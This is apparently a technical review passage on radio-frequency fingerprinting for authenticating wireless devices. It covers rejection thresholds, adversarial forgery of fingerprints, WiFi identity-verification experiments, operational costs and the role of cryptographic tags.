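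The threshold determines whether the system more often accepts rogue devices or rejects legitimate ones. For one rogue board at 30 to 40 decibels, the paper recommends a threshold of 0.0041 for security-critical systems and 0.0037 for consumer devices, where convenience matters more. These recommendations appear to be reversed, because the system accepts every packet with an error up to the threshold, so a higher threshold lets more rogues in.

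Ma and colleagues compared the autoencoder with three other methods, including ELogitNorm, which rejects packets that get a low top score from the classifier. In the best radio conditions, ELogitNorm separated one type of rogue board from genuine devices perfectly, with an AUC of 1. However, networks can give high top scores to devices they were not trained on, and ELogitNorm's AUC for another type was only 0.152, meaning that it scored that board as more likely to be genuine than an actual genuine device in about 85% of comparisons.

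An active attacker could go further and aim at both branches at once. Given access to the network, the attacker would look for a perturbation δ that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + β · max(0, e(x + δ) − τ)

The first term makes the classifier classify the packet as the chosen device t. The second is positive only while the autoencoder would reject the packet, and β sets its weight. Both branches are ordinary neural networks, so the gradient passes through them. Nobody appears to have tried this on the vision transformer.

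### Checking a claimed identity

A packet normally includes the claimed identity of its sender, so the receiver can compare the signal with that device alone, rather than with every enrolled device, and reject a poor match. In *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, Reising, Tyler and colleagues (2024) tested this approach against impostors that transmitted by radio.

The enrolled devices were eight WiFi adapters of the same model. The software turned each 16-microsecond preamble into a time-frequency image similar to a spectrogram and divided it into 212 patches. It calculated the variance, skewness and kurtosis of each patch and of the whole image, which gave 3 × 213 = 639 features. For each adapter, a support vector machine then learned to distinguish that adapter from the other seven. This type of classifier separates two groups by the widest possible margin.

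The attacker used either a USRP B210 (about $4,000) or a HackRF One ($470). In each attack, the attacker replayed the target's preamble or reshaped its own preamble with an autoencoder or a GAN, then attached new data and transmitted the frame. There were 48 attacks, covering every combination of eight targets, three methods and two radios. Reising and colleagues counted an attack as rejected if the system accepted at most 10% of its signals.

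Two ways of improving the features were tried. The first, matched filtering, compares each part of the preamble with an ideal copy of the known symbol, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. The second selects the patches with the highest entropy, those whose pixel values vary most, because these are assumed to be the most informative.

| Processing | B210 attacks rejected | HackRF attacks rejected | Highest share of forged signals accepted |
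|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19 of 24 | 23 of 24 | About 35% |
| Matched filtering | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 47.2% |
| High-entropy patches | 17 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 83.4% |
| Both | 17 of 24 | No total given | 81.3% |

Matched filtering alone produced the headline result of 45 of 48 attacks rejected. Adding a step that selected the most informative patches, those with high entropy, made the system easier to fool. Reising and colleagues suggest that this is because the high-entropy patches of the genuine and forged signals resemble each other. Entropy also measures variety within a patch rather than differences between devices, and noise raises it. The signal-to-noise ratio was only 9 decibels, so some of the selected patches may have been mostly noise.

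Matched filtering raised the total from 42 to 45 of 48. (The paper's conclusion gives the earlier result as 39 of 40, which would make 45 of 48 a decline, but the detailed results add up to 42 of 48.) The three remaining failures all involved the cheaper radio imitating the same adapter, which the filter had made more vulnerable. In these cases, 22.7%, 44.4% and 47.2% of forged signals were accepted.

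Reising and colleagues report that the system rejected at least 93% of the signals in each of the 45 attacks. If it accepted 7% and the errors were independent, an attacker who sent ten frames would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one accepted, so an operator would have to limit repeated attempts.

This is the most realistic defence test described here, because the forgeries passed through real transmitters, the air and the victim's receiver. But the attacker never used the verification system's outputs to improve a forgery. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's method, which copies impairments more directly, has also not been tested against this defence.

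In earlier experiments, Reising and colleagues got good results by adding signals from a "decoy", a radio of the same model as the attacker's, to the training data. With a HackRF decoy, the system accepted no more than 5% of the signals in any HackRF attack. The researchers consider decoys impractical in real use because the operator would have to know what equipment the attacker will use. An attacker class trained on one generator has much the same weakness.

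### What the defences cost

False rejections are likely to be the largest ongoing burden. A network that checks each of its 1,000 sensors every hour makes 24,000 checks a day. At the 2% error rate that Papangelo and colleagues report, 480 of these would be wrong. If all 480 were false rejections and an attacker made 24 attempts on the same day, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. In Reising and colleagues' tests with matched filtering, the system rejected up to 6% of an adapter's genuine signals.

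Combining several packets reduces these errors. *CSI-RFF* (2026), which fingerprints WiFi devices, detected 61.87% of attacks from a single measurement and 99.57% from 20, with no false alarms in either case. But *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* cites an argument that decisions based on several packets carry security risks. For example, an attacker could mix forged packets into a constellation image.

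A threshold also needs updating, because fingerprints drift over days. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* proposes updating it from genuine traffic, though the operator must be sure the traffic is genuine. Replacing the receiver causes a larger shift. According to *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), replacement lowers the system's confidence in enrolled devices, and careless adaptation to the new receiver can make the system assign high confidence to rogue devices. The paper's method still accepted 4.69% of rogue signals at a setting that accepted 90% of genuine ones.

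Adding a device takes the least work with methods that store examples. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues (2026), a nearest-neighbour method kept the features of the training packets, so a new device would require only new entries. Storage came to 78.2 megabytes for ten devices and would grow to nearly 8 gigabytes for a thousand. A closed-set network needs a new output and further training. With adversarial training, the operator also has to compute new attacks, and the method of Papangelo and colleagues requires training another generator.

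An attacker can also exploit each new enrolment. Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, studied rogue devices that transmit under a false identity while the operator collects training data, so that the classifier learns the rogue's fingerprint as the legitimate one. Their countermeasure flags suspicious softmax outputs and needs no keys. In tests with 20 legitimate LoRa boards and five rogue ones, it raised the AUC by 0.3 on average. The rogues were ordinary boards using false identities, so the tests did not cover forged fingerprints.

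Computation at the receiver is a smaller problem. Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, because FGSM adds a gradient calculation for every example and PGD adds one per step, but the finished network runs about as fast as before. The vision transformer and its autoencoder take 0.33 milliseconds per packet, much less than the 8.2 milliseconds of a LoRa preamble. They need about 212 megabytes of storage, which is easy for a server but too much for many small gateways.

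### What cryptography still covers

Cryptographic authentication does not depend on the shape of the waveform. In a common scheme, the device and the receiver share a secret key. The device uses the key to compute a short tag from the message and a counter, and sends all three. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ or the counter has already appeared. An impostor who copies the hardware's distortions perfectly still fails without the key. With a 32-bit tag, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

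The tag also stops attacks that exploit how an image is made. Forged packets mixed into a chunk would each need a valid tag, and a replayed packet would carry an old counter. If a perturbation makes the classifier misidentify a genuine device but leaves the bits readable, the tag still identifies the sender. The operator can accept the message and treat the fingerprint mismatch as a warning. Rejecting every mismatch would let an attacker block valid messages by disturbing only the fingerprint.

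Cryptography cannot stop jamming, and it fails if an attacker steals the key. A fingerprint may then reveal that a different radio is using the key, as it did with cloned phones. Small devices may also be unable to manage keys or run public-key methods. Yang and colleagues add that public-key methods need a certification authority, which may not be available. For devices that cannot hold a key, the fingerprint may be the only check on identity, in which case no other check would catch a successful forgery.
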